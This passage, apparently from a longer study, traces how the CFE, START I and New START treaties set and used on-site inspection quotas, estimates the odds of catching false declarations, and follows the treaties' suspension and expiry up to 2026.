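Other Soviet explanations may account for the rest. The Soviet Union said its army had merged several under-strength regiments into single divisional objects, turned weak divisions into storage sites, and cut vehicle numbers at some training areas below the threshold. Western experts gave a simpler explanation, that the Soviet Union counted each large base as one site where NATO would have counted several.

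These changes do not prove that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid inspections. It had another strong motive for moving equipment, because the treaty did not require it to destroy weapons that had left the area before the signing. Soviet officials told the United States that they had moved 57,300 pieces beyond the Ural Mountains, the treaty's eastern boundary. Some of the withdrawals also followed from cuts that Mikhail Gorbachev had announced in December 1988, before the talks began. The change to the chemical and communications units looks most like an attempt to reduce the quota, since it alone cut 72 visits from the opening period, but collecting scattered vehicles to send them east would also have caused it. Whatever the motive, the treaty allowed these changes, and they reduced the Soviet Union's expected number of visits by 44 percent.

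The US administration played down the loss. It told senators, in answers that the Federation of American Scientists has put online, that the lower number came largely from withdrawals and restructuring that the treaty permitted. It also said that each remaining object would probably hold more equipment, so inspectors would see more on each visit. The Soviet data support the second point. The 71,645 weapons in the November declaration averaged about 80 per object, but would have averaged 45 if spread over 1,600 objects. With either number of objects, a random fifth of them would on average contain a fifth of the weapons.

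Merging units can still help a state that cheats. Suppose two neighboring battalions each hide extra tanks. A 20 percent sample has a 36 percent chance of catching at least one of them if they are separate objects, but only a 20 percent chance if they are merged into one. Inspectors who choose the merged object must also count twice as many tanks in the same 48 hours. NATO's rejected formula would have been harder to exploit this way, since merging two regiments changes neither a country's area nor the number of its weapons.

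A second Soviet change did more damage, because it took forces off the list that still had their weapons. The Soviet army had transferred three motor rifle divisions to the navy as coastal defense units, and other equipment had gone to naval infantry, the strategic rocket forces and civil defense. SIPRI put the total at 5,457 tanks, armored vehicles and artillery pieces. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not limit naval forces. The other signatories disagreed, and the dispute delayed ratification until June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to reduce its holdings by as many weapons as its coastal defense and naval infantry units had.

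The settlement restored the limits on weapons but not the inspections. Coastal defense and naval infantry units did not count as objects of verification, so they added nothing to the Soviet quota. Inspectors could reach them only through challenge inspections, which the host could refuse. Internal security forces had the same exemption, according to the Senate committee report in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*. A state could therefore lower its quota by moving units to an exempt branch, even if their weapons still counted toward its limits.

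### NATO shares out 251 visits

The Soviet Union broke up before inspections began, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and other successor states took over its obligations, including its passive quota. The treaty entered into force provisionally on July 17, 1992, and all 29 parties confirmed it in November.

The treaty left each group of states to divide its own active quota. NATO gave the task to its Verification Coordinating Committee, which included all 16 allies. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the starting formula was that each ally's share of visits to the East would match its share of NATO's passive quota. For the United States that meant 8 percent, or about 20 of the 251 visits NATO planned. American officials asked for more because the United States had experience from the INF Treaty, could pay for many trips and contributed to NATO in ways that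 were not reflected in a count of units in Europe. The European allies wanted to inspect too, and the debate became heated. The committee eventually gave the United States 45 visits, or 18 percent. Some smaller allies did not want to build their own inspection teams, and gave their visits to the United States on condition that their inspectors could go along.

The staff then gave each ally three-day slots and a country to visit, and the ally chose which object to inspect. The schedule kept two NATO teams from turning up at the same base and NATO within the limit on simultaneous teams. It also spread out the visits to Russia, which most allies wanted to inspect.

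A team making two visits in one trip was entitled to 84 hours in the country, but NATO's schedule gave it a 72-hour slot. American teams made 22 trips with one visit and 11 with two, 44 visits in all, according to the history's chapter on baseline operations, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. They went to nine countries, most often to Russia. The United States canceled a 45th visit because of unrest in Georgia. Only one of the 44 was a challenge inspection, in Belarus. Russian teams had no such slots and visited ten American sites in two trips, which saved them most of the travel costs.

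Allies could learn much more by sharing their inspection results. Suppose that 15 of about 1,500 Eastern objects had false declarations. The 45 visits allotted to the United States, chosen at random, would have had a 37 percent chance of including at least one of them, while all 251 NATO visits together would have had a 94 percent chance. An ally with three or four visits could learn almost nothing from its own sample. But the treaty did not oblige allies to share their findings, and SIPRI noted that each government would decide for itself whether to pass on information and whether something counted as a violation. Guest inspectors helped with this problem. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists website, allied officers joined 22 of the American-led inspections, and Americans joined allied teams.

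### What the first inspections turned up

The largest discrepancy was found before CFE inspections began. American officials compared the Soviet data of November 1990 with their own estimates and told President George H. W. Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 items were missing. New intelligence later led the United States to lower its estimates, which closed much of the gap. Inspections could not have settled the question, because they began 20 months after the Soviet data was provided and the treaty did not cover equipment beyond the Urals.

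During the 1992 inspections, Russian and American officers disagreed repeatedly about where a declared site began and ended. The Americans said the negotiators had agreed on a specific definition of a declared site and on the access that went with it, and that Russia was now applying a different one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access* describes an exchange in which the American team leader, Jan Karcz, recorded the disagreement as an "ambiguity" in his inspection report and told his Russian counterpart that the inspecting side had the right to do so. The allies took a common position in the Joint Consultative Group, which eventually resolved the issue.

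The definition determined what a visit could reveal. Inspectors could examine everything on a declared site except areas that belonged exclusively to another object, so a host that drew the boundary tightly could keep extra tanks a short distance from the inspected regiment. Other restrictions were undisputed. Escorts could keep inspectors out of any room whose entrance was less than two meters wide, since no weapon limited by the treaty would fit through it. They could also declare places such as communications centers and prisons sensitive, but the host then had to say whether limited equipment was inside, and how much. These rules were reasonable ways to protect secrets, but they meant that a visit to a falsely declared object would not always expose the false declaration.

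### Suspension and withdrawal

The treaty's limits took full effect in November 1995. The quota then rose to 20 percent of declared units for 120 days before settling at 15 percent a year. The limits applied to two groups of states, a division that no longer made sense by then. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and that November the parties signed an adapted treaty with separate limits for each country. The adapted treaty never entered into force, because NATO states would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova.

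Russia also objected that the original treaty did not cover the Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). It considered the inspections too intrusive as well, and tried to foil Western ones when it could.

In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation and stopped accepting inspections. Its passive quota still formally existed, but the other parties could not enforce it. They went on inspecting one another but learned little about the largest army in the treaty's area. In November 2011 the United States and its NATO allies stopped sending Russia their data and accepting its inspectors. Russia left the Joint Consultative Group in 2015.

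Russia gave the 150 days' notice that the treaty required and formally withdrew on November 7, 2023, more than 20 months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO condemned the decision the same day, and the allies that belonged to the treaty announced they would suspend it for as long as necessary. The American suspension took effect on December 7.

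## START I and New START: fewer visits that each check more, 1991–2010

Like the INF Treaty, START I set a fixed number of visits instead of using a percentage rule like the CFE Treaty's. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which covered long-range nuclear weapons, on July 31, 1991, and it allowed 28 visits a year. Its successor, New START, allowed 18. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had told their negotiators to make verification simpler and cheaper, according to the US government's commentary for the Senate, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. American supporters of the treaty argued that its 18 visits could check as much as START I's 28.

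START I was in force from December 1994 until December 5, 2009. The two governments signed New START on April 8, 2010, and it entered into force on February 5, 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Inspections could begin 60 days later, so neither side had a right to inspect the other's long-range forces for 16 months after START I expired.

### Twenty-eight visits a year under START I

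The START I quota had three parts, each allowing at most two visits a year to any one facility. The figures come from the treaty text (the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*) and the American commentary on it (the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*).

| Kind of visit | Visits a year | What inspectors checked |
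|---|---|---|
| Data-update and suspect-site, combined | 15 | Numbers and types of weapons at a declared site, or whether a listed plant was secretly assembling mobile missiles |
| Reentry-vehicle | 10 | Whether one missile carried more warheads than the treaty counted for its type |
| Formerly declared facility | 3 | Whether a closed site was still closed |
| Total | 28 | |

On a data-update visit, inspectors compared what they found with the latest figures the host had supplied. They could go to missile and submarine bases, most bomber bases, storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. At a base for truck-mounted missiles, they saw the maintenance facility and one parking area of their choice, and the host had 24 hours to bring its launchers back.

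Inspectors could make suspect-site visits only at plants on an agreed list, which started with three for each side, so these were not challenge inspections despite their name. A plant joined the list if it began to make missiles at least as large as the host's mobile ones, or if the other side ended its permanent monitoring there. Each suspect-site visit used up one of the year's 15 data-update visits, much as CFE challenge inspections reduced the number of visits left for declared sites.

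Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile only during the ten reentry-vehicle visits, and only on one missile per visit. (A reentry vehicle is the part of a missile that can carry a warhead back through the atmosphere.) Under START I, every missile of a given type counted as carrying a set number of warheads, and inspectors checked that the chosen missile did not carry more. Missiles could carry fewer, so the official totals could be far too high. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) notes that the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, credited the United States with more than 5,900 deployed warheads, when the Pentagon put the number below 2,200.

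START I also allowed many visits that did not count against the 28. Between 85 and 205 days after the treaty took effect, each side could make a baseline inspection of every inspectable site, with up to ten teams working at once. Later, inspectors had 60 days to visit any new site and 60 days to confirm that a site had closed. They could watch the host destroy mobile missiles, and they continuously monitored the plants that assembled them. After an exercise in which mobile missiles left their bases, the other side could randomly choose up to 40 percent of the bases involved and check that the missiles had returned.

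### Ten Type One and eight Type Two visits

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, which could carry no more than 1,550 warheads in total. A third limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The host now had to declare how many warheads each deployed missile actually carried, so inspectors could check for that exact number instead of checking that the missile stayed under a maximum. Each bomber counted as one warhead because neither side routinely kept its bombers loaded.

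New START replaced START I's inspections with two types. Type One inspections, up to ten a year, covered bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. Type Two inspections, up to eight a year, covered storage depots, repair shops, test ranges, closed sites and places where the host country converted or eliminated weapons.

Twice a year, a host that was destroying solid-fuel missiles at a facility had to let the scrapped missiles pile up there until they made up about a quarter of the year's planned total, then tell the other side. Two Type Two visits were then enough to examine half of the missiles the host had planned to destroy there that year.

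### The case that 18 visits equaled 28

The Union of Concerned Scientists made this argument in July 2010, while the Senate was considering the treaty. A Type One visit to a missile base combined a check of the base's data with a warhead count, which had taken two visits under START I. Counting each of the ten Type One visits twice and adding the eight Type Two visits gives 28. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made the same calculation.

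| Task | START I visits a year | New START visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Check data at bases with deployed weapons | up to 15, shared with storage and other sites | 10 |
| Count the warheads on one missile | 10 | the same 10 |
| Check sites with only non-deployed weapons | from the same 15 | 8 |
| Check closed sites | 3 | from the same 8 |
| Total | 28 | 18 |

The equivalence holds only if every Type One visit goes to a missile or submarine base. Under START I, inspectors did not make reentry-vehicle visits to bomber bases, so a Type One visit to a bomber base replaced only one START I visit. If three of the ten visits went to bomber bases, the New START total would equal 25 START I visits, and inspectors would count the warheads on seven missiles that year instead of ten.

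Supporters also argued that inspectors had fewer places to check. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 35 Russian sites under New START and around 70 sites under START I, although the START I figure included sites in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. If every visit went to a different site, inspectors could reach 40 percent of the sites in a year under START I and 51 percent under New START.

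That improved the odds of detection only against a state that needed a fixed number of false sites. If two sites are false, random visits to 28 of 70 sites have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and visits to 18 of 35 sites have a 77 percent chance. If the number of false sites grows in proportion to the list, so that four of the 70 are false, the 28 visits have the better chance, at 88 percent.

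The comparison also leaves out everything that START I allowed outside its quota. The Union of Concerned Scientists explained most of the cuts by noting that American inspectors already had baseline data from the START I years, fewer sites were closing, and inspectors could still find mobile missiles at their bases. Permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant was a clearer loss. The George W. Bush administration had agreed to end it, and Russia refused to restore it. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could look for it. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quotes John Bolton, a former US under secretary of state, complaining that important START I requirements had been lost. Critics also questioned whether ten Type One visits were enough.

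### A Type One visit, step by step

To inspect a Russian base for silo-based missiles under New START, the United States gives notice at least 32 hours before its team lands, twice as long as under START I. Russia has named two points of entry, and the treaty database links every site to one of them. If the 35 sites were divided evenly between the two, Russia would know from the choice of entry point that the team was going to one of about 17 sites.

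The team has at most ten inspectors. Within four hours of landing, its leader hands the Russian escorts a paper that names the base and the type of inspection. Russia then has one hour to impose the pre-inspection restrictions. Missiles may not leave the base, nor may vehicles or containers large enough to hide one. Crews may not open closed silos or start work on the warheads. At a submarine base, the restrictions also cover ballistic missile submarines within five kilometers of the piers.

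Russia has 24 hours to bring the team to the base, compared with the nine hours START I usually allowed. According to the American commentary, the longer limit allows for safe travel and reduces late arrivals caused by bad weather and transport problems. It also means movement at the base may be frozen for most of a day before inspectors arrive, and until then the only outside check that nothing has moved is by satellite.

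On arrival, the team receives a briefing of up to an hour and a set of written figures. These include the total number of warheads on the base's deployed missiles and the number on each individual missile. The team leader chooses one missile for a warhead count only after receiving this information. The leader may also pick one silo that Russia has declared empty. If it contains a missile, the inspectors may count the warheads on that one too.

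The Russian crew takes the team to the chosen silo and may cover each reentry vehicle to hide its design, after the inspectors have examined the covers. The covers must leave the number of reentry vehicles visible so that the inspectors can count them. If the front section also holds objects that Russia says are not nuclear, such as decoys, the team can test them with radiation detectors. The warhead count has no time limit. The rest of the inspection can take up to 24 hours and may go on during the count if the team splits up.

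At the maintenance facility, the inspectors count every missile that is not deployed. The two sides then sign a report in English and Russian, in which the Americans may record anything they could not resolve. The team must leave Russia within 24 hours of returning to its point of entry, unless it has announced another inspection, which must be at a different base.

A Type One visit therefore combines a full count of some weapons with a very small sample of others, and the mix depends on the kind of base.

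| | Land-based missile base | Submarine base | Bomber base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted on | 1 deployed missile | 1 deployed missile | up to 3 bombers |
| Launchers declared empty | 1 checked | 1 checked | does not apply |
| Non-deployed missiles | all counted | all counted | does not apply |
| Time limit | none for warheads, 24 hours for the rest | the same | 30 hours |

### One missile from a whole base

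The warhead check is a two-stage sample in which inspectors choose a base and then one missile there. If five of a base's 50 missiles carry more warheads than declared, checking one at random has a 10 percent chance of finding a violation. Checking ten would raise the chance to 69 percent. The limit is probably one because the host has to open a launcher and uncover the front section of a live nuclear missile for each check.

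Even so, a single check could expose a false figure for any missile at the base, because the host has to write down its figures before it learns which missile the team will choose. But it writes them after it learns which base the team is visiting, so a host that had overloaded missiles at several bases could give true figures for that base and leave the others alone. Those figures would still have to match the data it had declared for the base in the regular exchanges, so the inspectors' evidence would be a mismatch between two documents rather than an extra warhead.

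The chance that one visit finds a falsely declared missile is the sum, over all the bases, of

*p* × (*x* / *M*),

where *p* is the probability that the team picks that base, *M* is the number of deployed missiles there and *x* is the number of those missiles with false declarations. Because the team checks one missile per visit whatever the size of the base, the result depends on how it chooses bases. The table shows this for a state with two bases, one with 90 missiles and one with 10, and ten false declarations in all.

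| Where the ten false declarations are | Team picks either base with equal chance | Team picks bases in proportion to their missiles |
|---|---|---|
| All at the large base | 5.6% | 10% |
| Nine at the large base, one at the small | 10% | 10% |
| All at the small base | 50% | 10% |

If the team gives each base the same chance, a missile at the small base is nine times as likely to be chosen as one at the large base, so a cheating state would hide its extra warheads at the large one. If the team weights its choice by the number of missiles, every missile has the same 1 percent chance of being chosen, and the state gains nothing by moving the warheads around.

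### Numbers on every missile

Under START I, inspectors could read unique identifiers, or permanent serial numbers, only on land-based missiles of mobile types. New START required an identifier on every long-range missile and heavy bomber. The host applied the number with its own technology and gave the other side a list of the numbers. The number also had to appear on the canister if the missile was in one, and on or near the launcher if the missile was deployed.

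According to the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, inspectors on a Type One visit could read the numbers on the missile chosen for the warhead count, on the bombers they had selected, and on every non-deployed missile at the site. On a Type Two visit, they could read almost all of the numbers.

The numbers made it harder to pass off one missile as another. A base that had declared 12 spare missiles had to show inspectors the 12 on its list. It could not make up the count with missiles borrowed from a depot the day before, because their numbers would be listed elsewhere. A state that wanted to keep a secret missile had to leave it unnumbered or give it another missile's number.

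Inspectors would discover a duplicate number only if they came across both missiles, or found one where the list did not place it. They also had to accept the host's choice of technology and of the place from which they read the number. The procedure, which the American commentary calls a spot check, worked best on missiles that the host had to show anyway.

### Rules on repeat visits, absent weapons and canceled trips

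Under New START, only two facilities a year could receive a second Type One visit, so a side that used its full quota of ten had to inspect at least eight different bases. Under START I, ten warhead checks could have gone to just five bases. New START's Type Two rule was looser. Any facility could receive up to two visits a year, so the quota of eight could go to as few as four facilities.

The Type One rule spread visits across many bases, but it also kept inspectors from choosing bases fully in proportion to their size. A base that held half of a country's missiles could still receive only two of the ten visits. The rule also meant that a country with fewer than eight bases could not receive all ten visits. A country with six bases could receive at most eight, and this limit would matter for AI inspections in a country with only a few large data centers.

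Weapons are often away from their bases. Before the team sets off, the escorts must therefore tell its leader how many deployed missiles or bombers are at the chosen base. The leader has a special choice if the share present is below

- 50 percent of the missiles at a land-based missile base,
- 30 percent of the missiles at a submarine base, or
- 70 percent of the bombers at an air base.

In that case, the team can go ahead, name another site linked to the same point of entry, or leave the country without losing the visit. START I had the same 70 percent rule for bombers, but for warhead checks at submarine bases and mobile missile bases, it gave the team this choice only if no deployed missiles were present. The threshold for submarine bases is probably the lowest because submarines spend much of their time at sea.

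The thresholds still leave many missiles out of reach. If 35 of a submarine base's 100 missiles are in port, the inspection goes ahead, but the team cannot choose any of the 65 at sea. A host could also send a submarine out after receiving the 32-hour notice, since the movement freeze may begin as much as 37 hours later. But a submarine that left port whenever inspectors were on their way would stand out in satellite images, and the host would not know which base the team would inspect.

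An inspection also did not count against the quota if inspectors canceled it for certain reasons outside their control. These included the host taking longer than 24 hours to bring them to the site, an emergency that forced the host to move frozen weapons, and an interruption for safety. Without this rule, a host could have used up the other side's quota with delays. The inspectors still lost the element of surprise, because the host now knew which base they had wanted to see.

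A host could also temporarily exempt a site from inspection in exceptional circumstances, for instance if an air base was supporting a military operation or a natural disaster had damaged a facility. It had to give the reason through diplomatic channels, and the two sides agreed that such exemptions should be rare. START I had allowed them only for air bases.

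## Could ten warhead inspections a year verify the limit? 2000–2026

START I and New START each let a side count the warheads on about ten of the other side's missiles a year. American analysts disagreed about how much anyone could learn from so few inspections, partly because they had different kinds of cheating in mind. The hardest kind to catch in time is a sudden reload, in which a country secretly puts warheads back on missiles it had emptied.

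### A reload that takes 19 days

*Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000), written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated the odds of catching such a reload under START II, a 1993 successor to START I that never entered into force. In 1997 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that by the end of 2003 their countries would deactivate the missiles START II was to abolish, mainly by removing their warheads, and that they would destroy the missiles by the end of 2007. During the four years between those deadlines, Russia could have put 1,540 warheads back on 154 SS-18 missiles, when START II would have allowed it no more than 3,500 warheads in all.

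Edenburn and Trost assumed that a crew needed 12 hours to reload an SS-18 and that Russia could reload eight a day, which would let it finish all 154 in 19 days. Ten inspections a year on random dates come about five weeks apart on average, so there is a nearly 60 percent chance that no team arrives during those 19 days. A team that came in the first few days would probably open a silo that the crews had not yet reached. Edenburn and Trost put the chance of discovering the reload before Russia had finished at a little under 25 percent. They estimated that the United States would need about 2,000 inspections a year, at a cost of about $20 million, for a 90 percent chance of discovery before Russia had reloaded 30 missiles.

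The result depends heavily on how fast Russia reloads its missiles. The table, from the study's appendix, shows how many of the 154 missiles Russia could reload before inspectors had an even chance of having detected the reloading.

| Inspections a year | 1 missile reloaded a day | 2 a day | 4 a day | 8 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 124 | all 154 | all 154 |
| 100 | 27 | 39 | 54 | 76 |
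| 1,000 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 |

A faster reload leaves less time for inspections. If Russia worked four times as fast, it could reload about twice as many missiles before the chance of discovery reached the same level. Cutting the number of reloaded missiles to a tenth would take about a hundred times as many inspections.

Satellites would have had to look even more often, because they cannot see through a closed silo door and must photograph the crew at work. The study estimated that 9,000 images a year, taken at random times, would give a 90 percent chance of doing so before Russia had reloaded 30 missiles. Images taken after the doors had closed again would reveal nothing, but an inspector can open a silo and find the warheads at any later date. After a complete reload, the next inspection would be practically certain to find them, so with ten inspections a year the United States would have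 learned of the violation about five weeks after Russia had finished.

Edenburn and Trost preferred sensors on the silo doors. A system that reported by satellite whenever a door opened would cost about $3.6 million a year for all 154 silos, though they considered it the least certain option because of false alarms, breakdowns and attempts to defeat the sensors.

Their estimate for ten inspections was generous because they assumed inspectors would arrive with too little warning for Russia to hide the evidence, which they acknowledged would be a significant departure from START procedures. They had also chosen a violation that was easy to recognize. A deactivated missile should have carried no warheads, so a single reloaded one would have proved that Russia was cheating.

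### Bond's objection and the reply

When the Senate considered New START and its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2010, the dispute over inspections was mainly about whether ten visits a year could expose false declarations if Russia kept making them for years.

Kit Bond, a Missouri Republican and vice chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, had reviewed classified assessments of how well the United States could monitor the treaty. Bond (2010), in *New START Treaty*, told the Senate that ten inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force. Even with full Russian cooperation, he argued, they could not show conclusively whether Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads. If inspectors found a missile with more warheads than Russia had declared, the total might still be below the limit, and Russia could always make some excuse.

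Bond preferred START I's fixed warhead count for each missile type, which the United States could check mainly with its own satellites. Under New START the United States would have to rely on inspectors, and he pointed out that Russia had obstructed warhead inspections of certain missiles under START I. He also said Russia could legally prepare a breakout by testing a missile with six warheads, deploying it with one and storing the other five nearby.

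In *Responding to Senator Bond on New START*, a Federation of American Scientists analyst accused Bond of misunderstanding both statistics and the purpose of inspections. The analyst conceded that ten visits were too few to build a statistical picture of the Russian force. But Russia had to declare the warheads on all its missiles, and inspectors only had to test whether the declaration was true. If Russia overloaded 10 percent of its missiles, ten random checks would have about a two-thirds chance of finding the violation, rising to about 90 percent if it overloaded 20 percent. The detection formula gives 65 and 89 percent. The chance of detection would keep rising with inspections in later years.

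The analyst also dismissed Bond's 2 to 3 percent as irrelevant, because inspecting ten sites out of a hundred gives essentially the same odds of detecting cheating as inspecting ten out of ten thousand. In a breakout, the United States could add warheads more easily than Russia could, because Russia's missiles would already be closer to full than American ones.

Bond asked whether inspectors could verify the total, while the Federation asked whether they could catch a false declaration. Bond was right that one overloaded missile would not prove a breach of the ceiling. Russia declared 1,447 warheads in September 2020 (Topychkanov, *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*). That was 103 below the limit, so Russia could have hidden five extra warheads on one missile and stayed well within it. But a government that intends to keep to the limit has little reason to falsify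 its figures, so a confirmed false declaration would have been strong evidence of a more serious violation.

### What the reply's odds assume

The Federation's 2 to 3 percent figure holds only if the share of overloaded missiles is fixed, and a government that cheats can choose that share. The Federation's analyst picked 10 percent because, in the analyst's view, nobody thought 10 percent more or fewer weapons would make a military difference. But the calculation was about 10 percent of the missiles, which could carry much more than 10 percent of the extra warheads.

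Suppose Russia has 400 deployed missiles, which fits Bond's 2 to 3 percent, and wants to exceed the ceiling by a tenth, or 155 warheads. If it puts one extra warhead on each of 155 missiles, ten random inspections have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If it puts five extra on each of 31 missiles, as in Bond's breakout example, the chance falls to 56 percent. If it puts five extra on each of 40 missiles, the 10 percent in the Federation's calculation, it would exceed the ceiling by 200 warheads, or 13 percent.

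The reply also assumed that inspectors picked missiles at random from the whole force, although they could inspect only one missile per visit and visit any base at most twice a year. Suppose one base holds 160 of the 400 missiles, 12 smaller bases hold 20 each, and Russia overloads 40 missiles.

| Where the 40 overloaded missiles are | How the team uses its visits | Chance of detection in a year |
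|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | ten missiles picked from the whole force (not possible under the treaty) | 66% |
| All at the large base | ten different bases, picked at random | 19% |
| All at the large base | two visits to the large base, eight elsewhere | 44% |
| Filling two small bases | ten different bases, picked at random | 96% |

Russia would again do best to hide its extra warheads at the largest base, and inspectors who understood this would go there twice every year. If the same 40 missiles stayed overloaded, the inspectors would have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one of them within five years.

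If three of the ten Type One visits went to bomber bases, the Federation's odds of detection would fall to 52 percent for 10 percent cheating and 79 percent for 20 percent cheating. Its calculation also assumed that inspectors always recognized an overloaded missile. Bond's point about obstruction under START I gives some reason to doubt this assumption, although New START gave inspectors clearer rules about the covers Russia could put over its warheads.

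The calculation also assumes that the violation lasts. If removing warheads takes as long as loading them, crews working at the Sandia study's pace could correct about 12 missiles in the 37 hours that might pass between notice of an inspection and the movement freeze. They would not yet know which base the team had chosen, so they would have to guess which 12 to correct. A country with 40 overloaded missiles could not rely on this, though one with five or ten might. The reply said that satellites would detect a rapid Russian attempt to load warheads. The Sandia estimate of 9,000 images a year suggests that this was too confident for silo-based missiles, although satellite images might also show trucks and other preparations.

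### How much cheating would matter

The Obama administration's case did not depend on inspectors catching every violation. In a letter reproduced in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote that Russia would not be able to achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout." He cited the verification rules and the design of American forces. Submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive an attack however many extra warheads Russia had, and the United States could add warheads of its own.

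The State Department had made the same argument in its verification assessment. Bond responded by asking what the treaty was worth if no amount of Russian cheating would be militarily significant. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, had told the committee that without a treaty, the United States would have to guess what Russia was building, and might build too little or too much in response. Chilton's argument justifies exchanging data even if inspectors cannot prove the total. Bond replied that a much more modest agreement could have provided the same information without reducing American forces.

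The committee thought it would be hard for Russia to keep extra warheads hidden. Overloaded missiles might stay out of inspectors' reach on a submarine or a mobile launcher, but they would have to come back to base for maintenance and training. Inspectors recorded the serial numbers of missiles at each base they visited, so after a few visits they could notice if particular launchers were away unusually often. The committee also doubted that Russia, which produced few missiles and submarines, could build a secret force large enough to matter. It still expected disputes over compliance, and asked for an annual report on how well Russia was keeping to the treaty.

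The Senate approved New START on December 22, 2010. American officials criticized it again after talks with Russia in August 2020. According to Topychkanov, the Trump administration spoke of "significant verification deficiencies" and objected that the treaty left out China.

### Nine full years of inspections

Both countries used their full quota while inspections lasted. Each made 18 visits in the first year, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012), an official tally, lists 14 U.S. visits and 12 Russian visits for the second year, but it stops on October 18, 2012, more than three months before the treaty year ended.

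The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) reports 328 inspections since February 2011, including four in 2020. The other 324 are the most that two countries, each allowed 18 inspections a year, could make in nine years, so both must have used their full quota every year, including the second.

| Period | US visits | Russian visits | Quota for each side |
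|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to February 2020 | 162 | 162 | 162 |
| February 2020 to February 2026 | 2 | 2 | 108 |
| Whole treaty | 164 | 164 | 270 |

By early 2020, American inspectors had made 90 Type One visits. If each had included a warhead count on a randomly chosen missile, and every count had matched the declaration, the United States could have been 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 percent of Russian missiles had false declarations throughout the period. The actual assurance was weaker, because some visits went to bomber bases and inspectors did not choose missiles from the whole force. The calculation also does not cover extra warheads loaded only from the final year onward.

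The two governments disagreed about compliance even with full use of the quota. The United States certified that Russia had complied with the treaty in 2019, but Russia continued to allege in 2020 that the United States exceeded one of the limits by 101 launchers and bombers, according to Topychkanov.

### The halt, the refusal and the suspension

In March 2020 the two countries agreed to pause inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They planned to resume after May 1 but never did, even though they extended the treaty in February 2021 for five years, until February 5, 2026.

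The United States and Russia were discussing how to resume inspections when Russia prohibited them at its sites in August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. On January 31, 2023, the State Department said that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing to allow inspections. Three weeks later, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation. He cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to achieve Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

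Russia sent formal notice of the suspension on February 28, 2023. It stopped providing data and notifications about its missiles but promised to observe the treaty's main limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin would not resume inspections and data exchanges unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data update due that March and, in June, by ending its notifications.

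Losing the data was probably more serious than losing the visits. Even if Russia had let inspectors back into a base, they would have had no current declaration covering the whole force to compare their findings with.

### Judging the limit without inspectors

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), an annual report that the Senate had requested, assessed Russia's compliance in 2024 without on-site inspections. The department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but judged that Russia was probably close to 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded that number at times. It could not certify that Russia was in compliance, although it did not find that the violations threatened American national security.

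Inspections alone could not have verified the limit, and the department wrote that even combined with data and notifications they would not have removed all uncertainty. If Russia had exceeded the limit by 20 warheads, with five extra on each of four missiles out of 400, ten random checks would have found at least one of the four only about 10 percent of the time. Data updates twice a year would have given the United States a starting total, and notifications would have reported missiles going into storage and submarines going in for long maintenance, which lower that total. The department considered all these measures together "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance, and thought that the risk of exposure during a Type One visit could discourage Russia from making false declarations.

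The finding supports part of each side's argument from 2010. Bond had said that inspections could not verify the exact total, and the State Department could not rule out an excess of a few warheads. But American officials could still rule out a large excess with high confidence more than four years after the last inspection, which suggests that satellites and other intelligence provided much of the assurance that the Federation had credited to random inspections. The department put further details in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell how much the earlier inspections contributed.

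### Expiry and the state of talks

In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never responded, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. That day, Trump wrote that nuclear experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

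No treaty now limits the two countries' nuclear arsenals. Later in February, a State Department official denied that there was a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the old limits (*State Department Official*). In September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement treaty should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

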